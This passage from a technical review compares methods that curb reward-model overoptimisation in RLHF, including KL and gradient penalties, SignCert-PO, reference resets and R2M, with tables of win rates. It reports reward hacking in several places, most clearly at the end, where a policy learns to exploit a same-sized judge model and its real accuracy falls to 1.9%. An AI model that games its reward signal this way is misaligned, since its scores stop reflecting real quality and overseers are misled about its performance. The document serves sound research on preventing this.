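These results come closer to comparing peaks, although they don't show how fast quality would have fallen afterwards. The gradient penalty did best at every size. The KL penalty also beat early stopping without a penalty, by 4 to 9 points. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The two studies used different training algorithms, and each result in the table comes from a single run of the pipeline, so the disagreement doesn't settle how KL penalties work. Still, it means a regularised reward model should be compared with a baseline that uses both a tuned KL penalty and early stopping.

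### How much the baseline's tuning matters

The two papers also report very different results for almost the same baseline. Both groups trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with Dr.GRPO and a KL penalty, and both used the same gold model. Ono and colleagues reported a win rate of 21.0%, while Ackermann and colleagues reported 62.2%. The higher figure matches the best SignCert-PO checkpoint, even though the baseline has no special protection against overoptimisation.

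Tuning is one possible explanation for the difference. Ackermann and colleagues tried six KL coefficients between 0.03 and 0.08, while Ono and colleagues tried 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, none of which fall in that range. Ackermann and colleagues also trained their reward models on more data, about 278,000 preference pairs compared with about 116,000 in the main experiment of Ono and colleagues. When Ono and colleagues used about 580,000 pairs, their baseline reached 63.3%, so additional data might account for the difference without any change in tuning. Learning rates and sampling temperatures also differed.

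More data changed the advantage of SignCert-PO as well. The table compares its best result over six values of q with the Dr.GRPO baseline.

| Preference pairs | Dr.GRPO (%) | SignCert-PO, best q (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| About 580,000 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3 | 77.9 |
| 2.3 million | 64.1 | 56.1 |

Ono and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when data is limited and does no harm when the reward model is already reliable, but their results are less consistent. The advantage was large again at 1.2 million pairs, and at 2.3 million the method did worse than the baseline at every value of q. They found that the reward model had overfitted at the largest sizes, and they report only one run for each of the three larger datasets.

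Ackermann and colleagues also show that gold reward can rise a great deal without any change to the reward model. They use reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. Resets raised the win rate of Pythia-1B from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no real difference with Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

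In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. If π₀ is the starting policy and each round of training reaches its optimum, then

π₁ ∝ π₀ · e^(r/λ)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/λ) ∝ π₀ · e^(2r/λ)

After k rounds with resets, the policy is proportional to π₀ · e^(k·r/λ), which is also the optimum of a single run with a KL coefficient of λ/k. Five rounds with a coefficient of 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long run at 0.06. In the experiment, the two approaches had similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but gold reward was much higher with resets. Neither the fixed KL coefficients that Ackermann and colleagues tried nor a coefficient that fell over time matched the resets.

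The training path can thus change the result even when the reward model and the theoretical optimum stay the same. A regularised reward model could produce a similar gain by changing the size or spread of its scores, without ranking responses any better. A best-of-n test would rule this out.

### Reward models that change during policy training

Another approach, off-policy corrected reward modelling, retrains the reward model as the policy changes. Three of Ono's co-authors had previously developed it. It uses importance weights to give more influence to training data that resembles the current policy's responses. Ono and colleagues applied it to Pythia-1B on TL;DR, retraining after every 100,000 samples in a run of 300,000. Retraining raised Dr.GRPO's final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%. SignCert-PO reached 60.0% without retraining and 62.3% with it, so the benefits of the two methods largely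 overlapped. The results with retraining come from a single seed.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without collecting new labels. An attention layer combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own hidden state, and the reward head scores the result. The language model inside the reward model stays frozen, so each update trains only the attention layer and the head.

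The training labels for these updates come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, R2M takes the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring responses and treats them as preferred and rejected in a Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss encourages one response in each group to stand out from the others.

The next table gives results with RLOO. The dialogue columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column shows win rates on TL;DR. The policies trained on 51,200 sampled responses for dialogue and about a million for summaries.

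| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Dialogue, Llama3-8B (%) | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled pairs | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M gave the best policy in all three tests, and the results with GRPO were similar. Updating only the head helped slightly on dialogue but lowered the win rate on summaries by more than 8 points, so frequent updates are not useful in themselves. When Huang and colleagues replaced the policy's hidden states with random noise, the Llama3-8B policy reached 25.4%, below the result with a fixed reward model, which suggests that the hidden states provide useful information.

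It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Its policies moved further from the reference policy and received higher rewards than those trained with the fixed reward model. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of effective training, but higher rewards from a changing reward model are not evidence of higher quality. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though they measure only the trained policy and cannot show whether its quality peaked earlier during training.

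R2M's self-made labels also risk reinforcing the reward model's errors, which the policy's hidden states might otherwise help correct. In the earlier example, the reward model scores brief, detailed and padded answers 0, 1 and 3, although padded answers are the worst. If all three appear in a group, R2M treats the padded answer as preferred and the brief one as rejected, and the update widens the gap between their scores.

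R2M improved accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 72.3% for the fixed reward model to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. The prompts in these pairs are similar to the training prompts. A best-of-n test with the final reward model would show whether the improvement also holds for the unusual responses that strong optimisation selects.

Huang and colleagues also present a theorem in which the upper bound on reward error is lower for R2M than for a fixed reward model. The theorem compares worst cases, so it does not prove that R2M's actual error is smaller.

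### Use by developers

According to Lambert, developers mostly train reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Some have also removed the KL penalty from policy training. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, which develop open models and dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In such tasks, including mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. The Kimi team, which develops another model family, kept the penalty for stability.

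Removing the penalty is riskier when a model supplies the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics problems, using a language model of the same size to judge its answers. The judge had access to the correct answers, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge. Without a penalty, the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty to 67.8%.
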